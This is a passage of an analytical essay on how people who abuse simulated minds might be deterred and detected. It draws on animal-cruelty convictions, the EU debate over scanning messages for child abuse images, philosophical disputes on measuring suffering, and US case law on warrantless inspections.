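It is hard to tell whether these laws have reduced cruelty. Courts in England and Wales sentenced 1,079 adults for causing unnecessary suffering in 2012 and 551 in 2019, according to the Sentencing Council's *Annex A Sentencing statistics*. The longer maximum sentence came later, so it can't explain this fall. Fewer people may have been cruel, or the authorities may have prosecuted fewer of those who were. Any fall in convictions after 2021 would be just as ambiguous.

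The American ban on distributing these videos was more than ten years old when the monkey groups formed, so it clearly did not deter everyone, though nobody knows how many more groups would have formed without it. Many of the cat torturers are in China, where torturing a cat is legal, which might mean that the threat of punishment deters people elsewhere. But the cat groups also started in China, and people there may simply have copied each other. If the longer sentences turn out to have little effect, that would fit the evidence that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

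### Abusers who never enter the records

Almost everyone convicted in the monkey cases had bought, sold, commissioned or shared videos. These activities are how people get caught, so the convictions don't show that most people who enjoy torturing animals do them.

Suppose there are 1,000 abusers, of whom 100 share recordings and 900 tell nobody. If police catch 20% of those who share and 0.1% of the others, they will catch 20 sharers and about one solitary abuser. Around 95% of known offenders will then be sharers, though only 10% of abusers are. If half of all abusers shared recordings, sharers would make up over 99% of known offenders. These percentages are so close that police could not work out from their own files how many solitary abusers there were.

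The way cruelty is discovered also affects what researchers say about offenders' characters. Addington and Randour describe an FBI study of 259 cases in which police had arrested someone for animal cruelty, and 73% of those people had also been arrested for something else. This may be because animal abusers commit many other crimes, but police are also more likely to discover cruelty when they are already investigating someone. A careful abuser with a clean record would therefore rarely appear in such a study.

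Solitary abuse of monkeys may be unusual, because most people in Britain or America cannot easily get one. They need people in Indonesia to catch, torture and film the animal, and they often pool their money to pay for it. Someone with a mind file and a suitable computer can torture a simulated mind alone, and repeat it without paying again. The monkey cases may therefore make abusers of simulated minds seem more sociable, and easier to catch, than they would be.

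Some operators who could abuse simulated minds alone would still want company. Cat torturers could also act alone, since cats are easy to find, yet many film the abuse and seek an audience. Operators who wanted admiration, money or new ideas would have the same reasons to share. We can't tell what proportion would do so, because nobody has counted the cat torturers who film nothing.

### Which clues would remain with a simulated mind

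Many clues that expose animal cruelty come from the animal's body. A simulated mind has no body outside the computer, though it might leave other evidence.

| Clue | Cruelty to an animal | Abuse of a simulated mind |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and smell | Neighbours may notice | Nothing reaches the neighbours except perhaps fan noise and heat |
| Injuries | A vet or visitor may see them | Nobody sees the mind unless the operator shows it |
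| Remains | Somebody may find the body | A deleted mind leaves no body |
| Shared recordings | The background may reveal the place | A virtual room gives no location, but a viewer may recognise the person |
| Other people involved | Buyers, suppliers or infiltrators may talk | The same, if the operator deals with anyone |
| Seized devices | Police may find videos and messages | Police may also find logs, mind files and saved copies |
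| The victim's account | An animal cannot give one | A simulated human could, if someone reached her in time |

The records on the computer could be very good evidence. A log might show when a mind was running, which settings the operator changed and what he did to the mind. But he controls the computer, so he can turn off the logging, encrypt the disk or install software like Poklek's that wipes everything.

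Many known offenders keep evidence they could have destroyed. Poklek had thousands of files, LeGresley kept an archive, and the woman in Wales had her videos on an ordinary phone. If abusers of simulated minds kept evidence in the same way, an unrelated search could expose years of abuse. This may be too optimistic, since offenders who delete everything are harder to convict and so appear less often in court reports.

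The greatest advantage investigators would have over animal cases is a victim who could describe the abuse. If police found an emulated woman running on the man's computer, she could tell them what he had done to her since he last started the file. If he had saved her at the end of an evening, investigators could start that copy and question her, though they would need to take care not to make her suffer again. She might remember many nights. An abuser who understood this would save nothing and restart from the original file each time, as the man in the spare room does.

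Police might also find it easier to infiltrate groups that abuse simulated minds. An undercover officer cannot torture a cat to gain admission, but he could submit a recording of a program that imitates agony and feels nothing. Unless the group had a reliable test for sentience, it couldn't tell the difference. Groups might respond by demanding the mind file to examine, but members who handed over stolen files would give the police better evidence than a video.

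Rescuing a simulated mind would also cost less than rescuing an animal. The Animal Sentience Committee notes that local authorities have to house and feed seized animals until a case ends, sometimes for a long time, and that the expense can discourage them from acting. Police could pause a simulated mind and store it on a disk until a court decided who should look after it, and they could do the same with a thousand copies almost as easily.

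## Child abuse images and the dispute over scanning private devices

Some email and messaging companies search their users' messages for child abuse images without suspecting any particular user. Most users have never sent such an image. European lawmakers have argued for years about whether finding the minority who do justifies searching everyone, and whether the search should extend to people's own phones and computers. Anyone who proposed inspecting private computers for simulated minds would face much the same argument.

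### Matching files against a list

The simplest kind of scanning looks for images already identified as illegal. A child-protection organisation keeps a database of verified images, and software calculates a hash for each one, a string of numbers that serves as its fingerprint. When a user sends a picture, the provider's software calculates its hash and checks it against a list of the hashes of known images. *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the regulation that permits this scanning in the European Union, describes the hash as unique and impossible to turn back into the image. A provider can therefore search for illegal images without keeping copies of them, and nobody has to look at pictures that don't match.

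With the most basic kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so an offender could escape detection by resizing the picture. Providers therefore use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar. Suppose the hash records 100 comparisons of brightness between parts of a picture. The software might treat two pictures as the same if at most five comparisons differ. If it allowed twenty differences, it would catch more cropped and edited copies but also flag more innocent pictures that resembled one on the list.

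Estimates of how often scanning wrongly flags an image differ enormously. According to Root.cz's *Chat Control*, the European Commission has repeatedly claimed an error rate of one in 50 billion images, while research by Bart Preneel, a professor at KU Leuven, puts it at up to 10%, especially for pictures that show only a face. Root.cz adds that Apple and Microsoft have confirmed his results and are working on a fix. Providers would surely have noticed if one in ten ordinary photographs were wrongly flagged, so the 10% presumably applies to unusually difficult pictures. Even so, Preneel's results make the Commission's figure very hard to believe.

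### Images that nobody has listed

A man who photographs his own abuse of a child creates an image that is not on any list of known abuse images. To find it, a provider needs a classifier, a program trained on examples to estimate how likely a new picture is to show abuse. The provider chooses how high the estimate must be before the program flags a picture. A low threshold will flag parents' photographs of their children in the bath, while a high one will miss real abuse.

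In September 2025, more than 500 scientists wrote in a letter that no machine-learning algorithm could find unknown abuse images without making many errors. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, quotes the letter in *‘Danger to Democracy’*. In a new letter in December 2026, more than 600 scientists said that nobody can currently build a reliable system with an error rate below a few percent, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. Even at a few percent, most alarms would be false, because nearly all the pictures people send are innocent.

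*Chat control proposes one law for two problems* argues that there are two difficulties. One comes from scanning everyone instead of only suspects, and better models, higher thresholds and more human reviewers can all reduce it. The other comes from looking for new material, where it may be unclear what the error rate means. A picture either is or isn't a copy of a listed one, but somebody has to judge whether a new picture shows abuse, and reasonable people may disagree about some of them. The EU regulation leaves that judgement to humans by barring providers from reporting new material until a person has confirmed it.

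### Apple's plan and scanning on the device

A provider can compare pictures with a list of known abuse images only if it can see the pictures. End-to-end encryption prevents the provider from seeing them by scrambling each message on the sender's device and unscrambling it only on the recipient's. Client-side scanning avoids this obstacle by using software on the user's device to check a picture before it is scrambled.

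In 2021 Apple announced that it would scan for child abuse images on its customers' devices, and it later dropped the plan. The same year, prominent cryptographers and security researchers examined client-side scanning in general in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They acknowledged its main attraction, that little or no information leaves the device unless the software finds targeted material. They still concluded that it creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone, and that its help to the police is doubtful at best because it can fail and people can evade or abuse it. They also rejected the claim that scanning on the device is itself a security feature.

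Apple never carried out its plan to scan devices, so the plan produced no record of offenders caught or customers wrongly accused. Both sides have to argue from predictions and from what companies have found on their own servers.

### Where EU law stands in late 2026

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, and since 2021 companies have relied on a temporary exemption to scan them voluntarily. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics called "chat control". Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the proposal would have let a court or independent authority order a provider to scan for abuse images for up to 24 months, even if its service was encrypted. It would also have allowed orders for up to 12 months of scanning for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child to abuse them.

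The European Parliament decided in 2023 that these orders should not cover encrypted messages. The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, could not agree among themselves. In October 2025 Denmark, then chairing the Council, proposed dropping compulsory scanning and making the voluntary exemption permanent. The Council then adopted a position without compulsory orders, and negotiations with the Parliament began on 9 December 2025, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

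Meanwhile, on 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary exemption, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. The exemption expired on 3 April. Root.cz reports that the large companies said they would keep scanning anyway.

The governments tried again in the summer. On 9 July members of the Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting the new text, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. The text survived because rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains. But the Parliament amended it to exclude all end-to-end encrypted communications. The Council accepted the amendment on 23 July. France agreed only to avoid delaying the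 law, and the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records France's "serious concern" about leaving out encrypted messages. The law was published on 28 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026).

The regulation applies until 3 April 2028. It allows providers to scan but does not require them to, and it does not cover audio. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to work out what the messages mean. Providers must delete their data on a suspected case within 12 months. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan on this basis. The regulation does not permit anyone to examine a file that stays on its owner's computer.

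In early December 2026 the permanent law was still undecided, and negotiators were due to meet on 8 December for what they expected to be the last round. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, from the same news site, reports that the Parliament would allow only suspicion-based searches of individual users, for known material and with a judge's approval. The Council and the Commission want to keep letting companies voluntarily scan everyone's messages. According to a leaked document, Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had also proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan on people's devices.

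### The argument from victims

Supporters of general scanning argue that the police often have no suspect until a company sends them a report. If companies could scan only people whom a judge already had reason to suspect, an offender with a clean record and discreet habits might never be noticed. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs, said up to 80% of investigations into child sexual abuse rely on reports from online providers. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that, as the exemption neared its end, the director of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about how the expiry would affect investigations.

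A report can lead the police to a child who is being abused now, because the sender may also be an abuser, which the police may discover when they search his home. According to the EU regulation, voluntary scanning has helped to identify and rescue victims. The regulation also states that victims suffer again when pictures of their abuse circulate for years, so stopping a copy does some good even if the police rescued the child long ago.

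Brunner's figure is important, but it comes from a politician arguing for a law, and "up to" means the actual number may be lower. It also describes investigations rather than offenders, so, like the monkey torture convictions, it over-represents people who share their material.

The number of reports would not settle the matter either, because several reports may concern the same picture and some are mistaken. Counts of children found and offenders convicted are more useful. The regulation requires each EU country to publish both every year, along with the number of reports, and the first figures are due by the end of July 2027. Even these figures will not show how many of the offenders the police would have caught without scanning. The lapse in 2026 might have given some idea, but not if the companies did carry on scanning.

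Child-protection organisations also think that critics exaggerate the errors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection points out that opponents of PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that matches known images, made similar predictions years ago. Its *EU academic letter response* says "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". This is a fair answer to people who expected matching known images to overwhelm the police with false reports, but it is less reassuring about classifiers, which have to recognise new images.

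Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation told TechRadar that the problem was too large for detection to cover only individual suspects. On 2 December 2026 the charity warned the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators reached an agreement quickly (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

### The argument from misuse

The scientists' letter of December 2026 compares scanning messages before encryption to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. A camera might save a few victims of domestic violence, but most people would still refuse to have one. An Internet Watch Foundation executive has dismissed the scientists' technical objections as "misconceptions" about how detection works. But a better technical explanation would not answer the camera comparison, because someone might object even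 to a camera that never made a mistake.

Another objection is that the scanner could later be used to look for other material. Software that compares pictures with a list works equally well whatever is on the list. Because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, users cannot check whether the list contains only child abuse images or also, say, a cartoon that mocks the president. A government that wanted to know who was sharing the cartoon would only need to get its hash added to the list. Scientists warned about this kind of expansion in 2025, according to TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*. How much weight to give this possibility depends largely on how far people trust future governments and the organisations that keep the lists.

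Privacy protects abused children too. The EU regulation notes that victims need secure ways to talk to a trusted adult or a lawyer, and that criminals could exploit any weakening of encryption. A child who believes software scans every message may be less willing to ask for help.

The objection most relevant to deliberate abusers is that they can evade the scanner. An offender who knows that his phone scans pictures can buy another phone, install different software or edit the pictures until they no longer match. The scanner would then catch careless offenders while still examining everybody else's pictures. Supporters can reply that careless offenders abuse children too. If Brunner's figure is even roughly right, many offenders still use services that scan, although companies have scanned openly for years. The trials of warning messages also suggest that some people stop when they learn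 that somebody might trace them.

Evasion is therefore a weaker objection to scanning for images than it first seems, and the dispute is mainly about how much intrusion people will accept to help children. EU lawmakers have so far let companies scan ordinary messages, but after more than four years of negotiation they have not required anyone to scan private devices. That does not prove that device scanning would be wrong. But campaigners for inspection to protect simulated minds would probably find it even harder to win support, because almost everyone agrees that child abuse is terrible and that its victims are real, and at first there would be no such agreement about simulated minds.

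### Banning the tool instead

AI image generators make list matching less useful, because every picture they produce is new. An offender with a suitable model on his own computer can make as many as he likes without contacting anyone, and none of them will be on a list until he shares them and somebody reports them.

Legislators can ban AI models made to produce child abuse images as well as the images themselves. Britain's approach is an offence that covers such models. The EU has concentrated on the material. In June 2026 negotiators agreed on a directive that updates the EU's criminal law on child abuse. WeProtect Global Alliance (2026), an international child-protection group, says the directive covers AI-generated images. Each member country must still write it into its own law.

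A ban on tools has two clear advantages over scanning. Few people have an honest use for a model built to make child abuse images, so the ban does very little harm to innocent people. Like a ban on possessing mind files without permission, it also makes conviction easier once the police have seized a computer, though they still need a reason to seize it.

A similar law for simulated minds might prohibit software built to torment them, such as a program that disables the distress alarm and restarts the mind whenever it loses consciousness. This would make abuse less convenient and help convict people who distributed the software. It would do less to stop the abuse itself, because a deliberate abuser may not need special software. The ordinary program that runs a mind controls everything the mind sees and feels, so the operator can use it to make the mind's surroundings unbearable. Banning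 that program would also prevent people from running contented minds.

### What carries over to simulated minds

List matching could protect some people whose brain scans leak. The woman whose mind file ended up in the spare room could give its hash to an organisation like the Internet Watch Foundation, and hosting companies could then block and report anyone who uploaded the file. This might work quite well against people who trade stolen minds through ordinary online services.

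Hash matching would work less well on a mind that is running. A running mind changes from moment to moment as it forms memories, so it would stop matching a basic hash almost immediately. A more tolerant hash, like those used for pictures, might still identify the same mind, but nobody knows how to make one for minds. Either kind of hash would also miss any mind that nobody had listed, including one the operator had made himself.

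A match would also be weaker evidence of abuse. A child abuse image is evidence of a crime wherever it is found, but the same mind file could belong to a man who torments the woman in it or to a host she chose because she likes living there. To tell them apart, a scanner would have to recognise suffering. Developers can train image classifiers on verified examples, and a reviewer can usually tell what a flagged picture shows by looking at it. There are no verified recordings of a simulated mind in pain, and a reviewer who looked at the numbers in a computer's memory would see nothing that resembled pain.

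In one respect, the case for scanning is stronger with simulated minds. A picture records abuse that happened somewhere else, often years earlier, so finding it may come too late to help the child. The abuse of a simulated mind happens entirely inside the computer, so a scanner there really would be like a camera in the living room, and it could lead the police to the victim while she could still be saved.

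But the scanning that produces reports today catches pictures as they pass through a company's service, and the man in the spare room sends nothing to anyone. To reach him, the scanner would have to be on his own computer, where Abelson and colleagues think it does not belong and where he could remove it. He has also disconnected the computer from the network, so even a scanner that worked perfectly could not report what it found.

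## How much harm a few abusers could do

Defaults, norms and the law could stop nearly everyone who would mistreat a simulated mind and still leave most of the suffering, because one operator with enough hardware might do more harm than thousands of people who forget to check a setting.

### Measuring the harm

Bostrom and Shulman list several ways in which the quantity of conscious experience can vary. There can be more minds, one mind can have an experience many times, and an experience can last longer for the mind that has it. They calculate this subjective duration by multiplying clock time by the speed of the computation. Pain also varies in intensity. Their list suggests a rough formula for the harm an abuser does:

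harm = copies × clock time × speed × intensity

Suppose the man in the spare room runs ten copies of a mind for four hours at 100 times normal speed. Each copy lives through 400 hours, so together they suffer for 4,000 hours, or more than five months. If he restarts them from the file the next night, the repeats count as ten more copies.

Of the four factors, only clock time is easy to measure. Nobody has a unit for intensity. Multiplying intensity by duration also implies that enough hours of mild discomfort are worse than an hour of agony, which many people deny.

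Whether more copies means more harm is disputed, because copies that run the same program with the same inputs have exactly the same experience, and it isn't obvious that ten identical pains are worse than one. Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that they are. If they weren't, making a million copies of a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so added suffering couldn't be a reason against it. He also points out that the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. If identical pains counted only once, nobody in such a universe could cause any pain, because an identical one would already exist.

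The philosopher Arnold Zuboff takes the opposite view. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, and a surgeon who swaps their matching parts one at a time. If you are one of the brains, you don't cross the table at any single step, yet at the end you are on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, one for each lump of brain.

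This dispute concerns only exact copies, which limits its relevance to abuse. If the man says something different to each copy, their experiences diverge and each one counts on either view. But more unusual kinds of minds could be difficult to count. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *Counting Subjects* that a system may have an indeterminate or fractional number of conscious subjects.

The effect of speed on suffering is also contested. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a computation in half the time produces the same experience, so a mind at 100 times normal speed would suffer 100 times as much in an hour. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, doubts this, though he discusses a case that seems to support it. Tiny probes record a woman's brain activity throughout her life. After her death, people use the recording to simulate her life at different speeds, once within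 an hour and once over decades. Many people feel that the simulated lives must contain equal amounts of suffering, because they feel the same from the inside.

Mogensen replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. To say that two lives feel the same, we have to match the moments of one with the moments of the other, and matching them by subjective time presupposes that subjective time is what counts. He also considers the theory that consciousness comes in separate moments with unconscious gaps between them. On that theory, a mind could suffer more per hour if extra painful moments filled the gaps, but only until the gaps were full. If each moment lasted twice as long as the gap after it, an hour of pain could become at most 1.5 times worse. Mogensen admits that the intuition in favor of subjective time is hard to give up, and he does not claim to have proved that clock time is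 the right measure.

If suffering should be measured in clock time, the 4,000 hours in the spare room become 40. But an abuser who wanted to do as much harm as possible could run more minds at normal speed instead. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take about twice the hardware, up to speeds far above the human one. Hardware that could run ten minds at 100 times normal speed could therefore run roughly 1,000 minds at normal speed. If the abuser treated each mind differently, they could cause 4,000 hours of suffering whether it is measured in clock time or subjective time, and whether or not identical copies count separately.

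### Why a small group can matter most

In an invented example, 100,000 careless operators each cause 1 unit of harm and 1,000 deliberate abusers each cause 10. Defaults, norms and the law together cut the careless harm by 90% and the deliberate harm by 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from careless operators | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm from deliberate abusers | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Total harm | 110,000 | 17,000 |
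| Deliberate abusers' share | 9% | 41% |

The measures remove about 85% of the harm if each abuser causes 10 units. If each causes 1,000 units instead, perhaps because he runs a hundred times as many copies, the measures cut the total only from 1,100,000 to 710,000, a drop of 35%. Deliberate abusers, still only about 1% of the operators, then cause nearly all of the remaining harm.

The result would be worse if the measures stopped 30% of the abusers but less than 30% of the deliberate harm. The abusers who give up are probably the least committed, and Shavell observed that people who benefit from doing more harm are harder to deter. Suppose 990 abusers cause 10 units of harm each and another ten cause 100,000 each. If 300 of the 990 stop, the number of abusers falls by 30%, but deliberate harm falls by only 0.3%.

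A few episodes also account for most deaths from mass violence, though the concentration is much less extreme than in this example. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and the ten worst account for 68% of the deaths. The killers were mostly governments and armies, so we can't use this figure to predict what private abusers would do. But it does show that counting perpetrators can be misleading when some have far greater means than others.

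Numbers like these could also support the milder measures. An indifferent company with a million unhappy simulated workers might cause more suffering than all the sadists in the country combined, and the threat of damages could work well as a deterrent to a company with money to lose. Whether deliberate abusers would cause most of the remaining harm depends on how much harm each of them could do and would want to do.

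### Suffering beyond what animals can feel

A contributor to an effective altruism forum who called for protecting digital minds rejects the objection that simulated minds would add little to the world's cruelty because people can already torture animals in secret. He or she argues that someone could optimise a digital mind to suffer far more than any biological organism can, and might also be able to prolong the suffering. If so, the most intense suffering in the future would be deliberately engineered.

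Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to think simulated minds could suffer more intensely than humans can. Evolution presumably adjusted pain and pleasure to produce about as much effort as an animal's reproduction required. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many, which may be why the worst pains are stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer has no such reason to limit pain to the level that gets an animal out of a fire. Shulman and Bostrom are mainly interested in engineered bliss and call the idea speculative, but they add that misery outside human experience might be possible too.

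They also consider whether a feeling that takes up all of a mind's attention would be as intense as a feeling can get, and suggest that a larger, more conscious mind could still contain more of it. An abuser might not need such a mind. A tortured animal eventually faints or dies, but an operator could disable fainting in a simulated mind and restart it after each death.

Most abusers probably lack the skill to redesign a mind's capacity for pain. Some evidence from language models suggests that direct manipulation can have stronger effects than ordinary mistreatment. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that ordinary inputs such as repeated rejection put models into welfare-like states, but that these are weaker and less consistent than the states researchers produce by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity directly. The paper's argument doesn't depend on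 the models being conscious, so this is not evidence that they suffer. But if a skilled abuser made a mind that suffered more than a human can, he could share the file with people who had no such skill.

### What limits a private abuser

Computing power is the firmest limit at present. According to the simplified estimates in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a modern graphics processor could emulate a worm's or a fly's brain. A mouse brain would probably need a small cluster of processors, and a human brain would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the giant computing facility of the AI company xAI. If that is right, nobody could run a human mind at home on today's hardware, even with a perfect mind file.

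This protection would weaken as computing became cheaper. If the cost of running a mind halved every two years, someone who could barely afford one mind today could afford about a thousand in twenty years, and many more people could afford their first. Abusers could also target simulated animals. Bostrom and Shulman think that dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows are more likely than not conscious, and the monkey-torture groups show that some people would pay to hurt such animals.

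Control over mind files limits how many people can abuse simulated minds, but it does little to limit the harm each abuser can do, because he needs only one file to make as many copies as his hardware can run.

A sadist's own attention may limit him more. If he enjoys only the suffering he sees, he would have little use for a thousand copies running in the background, or for a mind running at a hundred times normal speed, which he could not follow. Customers of the cat-torture groups pay to choose how one particular cat will die, which suggests that at least some sadists care more about individual victims than about numbers.

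Other sadists might not have this limit. Someone who wants more suffering to exist could enjoy just knowing that a thousand minds were in pain. In a group whose members compete for admiration, people could boast about how many victims they have. And a man who wants to watch for only four hours a day may leave the mind running while he sleeps and works, which multiplies the harm by six without giving him any more pleasure.

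Operators who abuse minds for money can also do more harm than they could personally watch. If each customer wants a private victim, the number of victims grows with the number of customers. An extortionist might threaten to torture a million copies of someone's daughter because a million sounds worse than one. If he carried out the threat, the number of copies he could torture would depend on his hardware rather than on how many he could watch.

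### Why someone who wants to punish may not stop there

A person who runs a simulated hell for the guilty wants them to suffer whether or not he sees it. He might start the program and never look at it again. Running it fast would also help him, because at 1,000 times normal speed a war criminal could serve a thousand-year sentence in one calendar year.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want the suffering to be extreme or permanent. But fanatics may think that everyone who rejects their ideology deserves punishment, and that no punishment is too severe or too long. The essay also suggests that fanatics care more than other people about scale, as Hitler did when he planned a thousand-year Reich.

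The essay reports an online survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. The researchers counted participants who agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved unbearable pain forever. Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

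These percentages probably overstate how many people would build a hell if they could. The essay warns that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, that the samples did not represent the countries' populations, and that many participants contradicted themselves or may have rushed through for the money. It also notes that most religious believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. Support for creating hell had a correlation of only 0.25 with sadism, so many who favoured it may not be sadists.

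A private punisher still has to pay for computing and get the mind files of the people he hates. He could copy a single file, but he may see little justice in punishing the same man a thousand times. If he had enough files and money, he would have no obvious reason to stop.

### Malevolent people in power

The worst case is someone with the resources of a state. Althaus and Baumann worry about malevolent people mainly because such people often gain power, and they think those who don't are unlikely to have much effect on the long-term future. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again. But he saw almost none of the millions of other deaths he caused, so the limits of his attention didn't protect those victims.

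Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced technology could let a sadistic ruler create suffering on an unprecedented scale. If he could have his mind emulated, he might rule indefinitely, and if he controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him. They admit that such scenarios are speculative and that political instability and extremist ideologies may explain past atrocities better than dictators' personalities do. They also call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers such as war fairly weak.

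A ruler who torments a million minds around the clock causes 24 million hours of suffering a day, as much as six million private abusers who each torment one mind for four hours a night. The ruler also has no need to hide. He can take mind files from hospitals, rewrite the law and choose the judges, and any inspectors would probably work for him.

Preventing this mostly means keeping such people out of power. Althaus and Baumann recommend strengthening democracy and developing cheat-proof tests for malevolent traits, which could be used to screen leaders and the first people to have their brains emulated. They compare this screening to a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators interview a candidate's former spouses, friends and neighbours. Most people would find that unacceptable for a routine job, and presumably also for buying a computer, so such screening could do little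 about private abusers.

Some abusers would fall between these extremes. A billionaire who owned a data centre could torment far more minds than someone with a single machine, without controlling the police or the courts. But he would need staff to run the data centre, and any of them might notice what it was doing and report him.

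## Kinds of inspection and what each would find

The man in the spare room has no staff who might report him, so finding him might take an inspection. How inspectors choose which computers to examine largely determines their chance of finding him and the number of innocent people affected.

### Ways of choosing whom to inspect

Under continuous monitoring, software or a chip component checks everything a computer runs and reports abuse as it happens. The authority needs no information about the operators, but it must either know of every computer that could run a mind or make manufacturers build the monitor into all of them. Only this method could be relied on to interrupt the man on his first evening. It also intrudes on every owner constantly, as scanning private devices for child abuse images would.

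Random checks intrude on far fewer people. The authority keeps a register of powerful computers and inspects a random sample each year. Inspectors would find whatever was on the computer that day, such as a running mind, a saved copy of one or a log of earlier use. Owners who aren't picked keep their privacy, but they know they could be picked next time, and the authority hopes this will deter them from abuse.

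A licensing authority could require a licence for every company that hosts minds and every clinic that scans brains, then inspect them regularly. It would know whom to visit from their applications. These checks would intrude mainly on businesses that chose the work and on their customers. They would be good at finding indifferent operators, such as a company that had switched off its simulated workers' distress alarms. But they would miss a man who abuses simulated minds in his spare room, because he would never apply for a licence.

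A suspicion-based search needs evidence against a particular operator, but it intrudes only on him and on others who use his computer, including any minds that live there. It is more likely to find abuse than a random check, because the police already have a reason to look, but it won't catch an abuser who leaves no evidence.

Some searches are hard to classify. The blog post *Perfect Eavesdropping* discusses law professor Jonathan Zittrain's hypothetical case in which police find instructions for a terrorist attack on a laptop and want Google to search every Gmail inbox for the same text. Zittrain points out that no one can get a warrant to search an entire city, although this search would pick out only messages containing those exact words. After the leak of the woman's brain scan, the police might similarly want to search every computer for her mind file. They would have good evidence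 of a crime, but would lack evidence against nearly all the people whose computers they searched.

In *The Architecture of Privacy*, Lessig (1999) distinguishes the part of a person's life that is monitored from the part that can be searched, and argues that the balance of privacy depends on existing technology. A simulated mind in a locked room is an extreme case, because neighbours and friends would notice almost nothing, while a search of the computer might recover a record of every evening's activity.

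### What American law allows

American courts have long had to decide when officials may inspect property without suspecting its owner. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause". In a criminal investigation, probable cause means a good reason to expect to find evidence in a particular place.

In November 1963, a housing inspector on a routine annual visit to a San Francisco apartment building learned that a tenant was living on the ground floor, apparently in breach of the building's permit. The tenant refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him for refusing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that he was entitled to insist on a warrant. It also made such warrants fairly easy to get. The inspector needs no reason to suspect the particular home if the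 city has reasonable standards for choosing homes, based on factors such as the time since the last inspection or the condition of the area.

The Court gave several reasons for this lower standard. The public had long accepted housing inspections. Nothing else would work as well, because a hazard such as faulty wiring cannot be seen from outside and even the occupant may not know about it. The inspections were also neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime. By contrast, the Court said, police could hardly justify searching a whole city for stolen goods.

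A simulated mind that suffers because its operator forgot about it is much like faulty wiring. Outsiders can't see the problem, the operator may not know about it, and an inspector could get him to fix it without treating him as a criminal. Searching for people who torture minds on purpose is more like searching for stolen goods. The reasoning in *Camara* therefore supports inspections aimed at careless operators much more than inspections aimed at deliberate abusers. Even for careless operators the comparison is imperfect, because a computer holds far more information about its owner's private life than wiring does.

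In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement to private business premises. The Court later made an exception for a few "closely regulated" industries, which officials may inspect without a warrant. The best-known example is a Brooklyn junkyard where, in 1982, five plainclothes police officers asked the owner, Joseph Burger, for his licence and his record of the cars and parts he held. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, and a police computer showed that some were stolen.

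In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), the majority upheld the inspection. They set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law must do the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

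The majority accepted that surprise was essential because stolen cars pass quickly through a junkyard. They also held that an inspection scheme may share the criminal law's aim of deterring crime, and that police may act on evidence of other crimes they come across. A legislature could use this reasoning to justify unannounced visits to companies that host simulated minds. Inspectors would check licences, consent records and alarm settings, and call in the police if they found torture.

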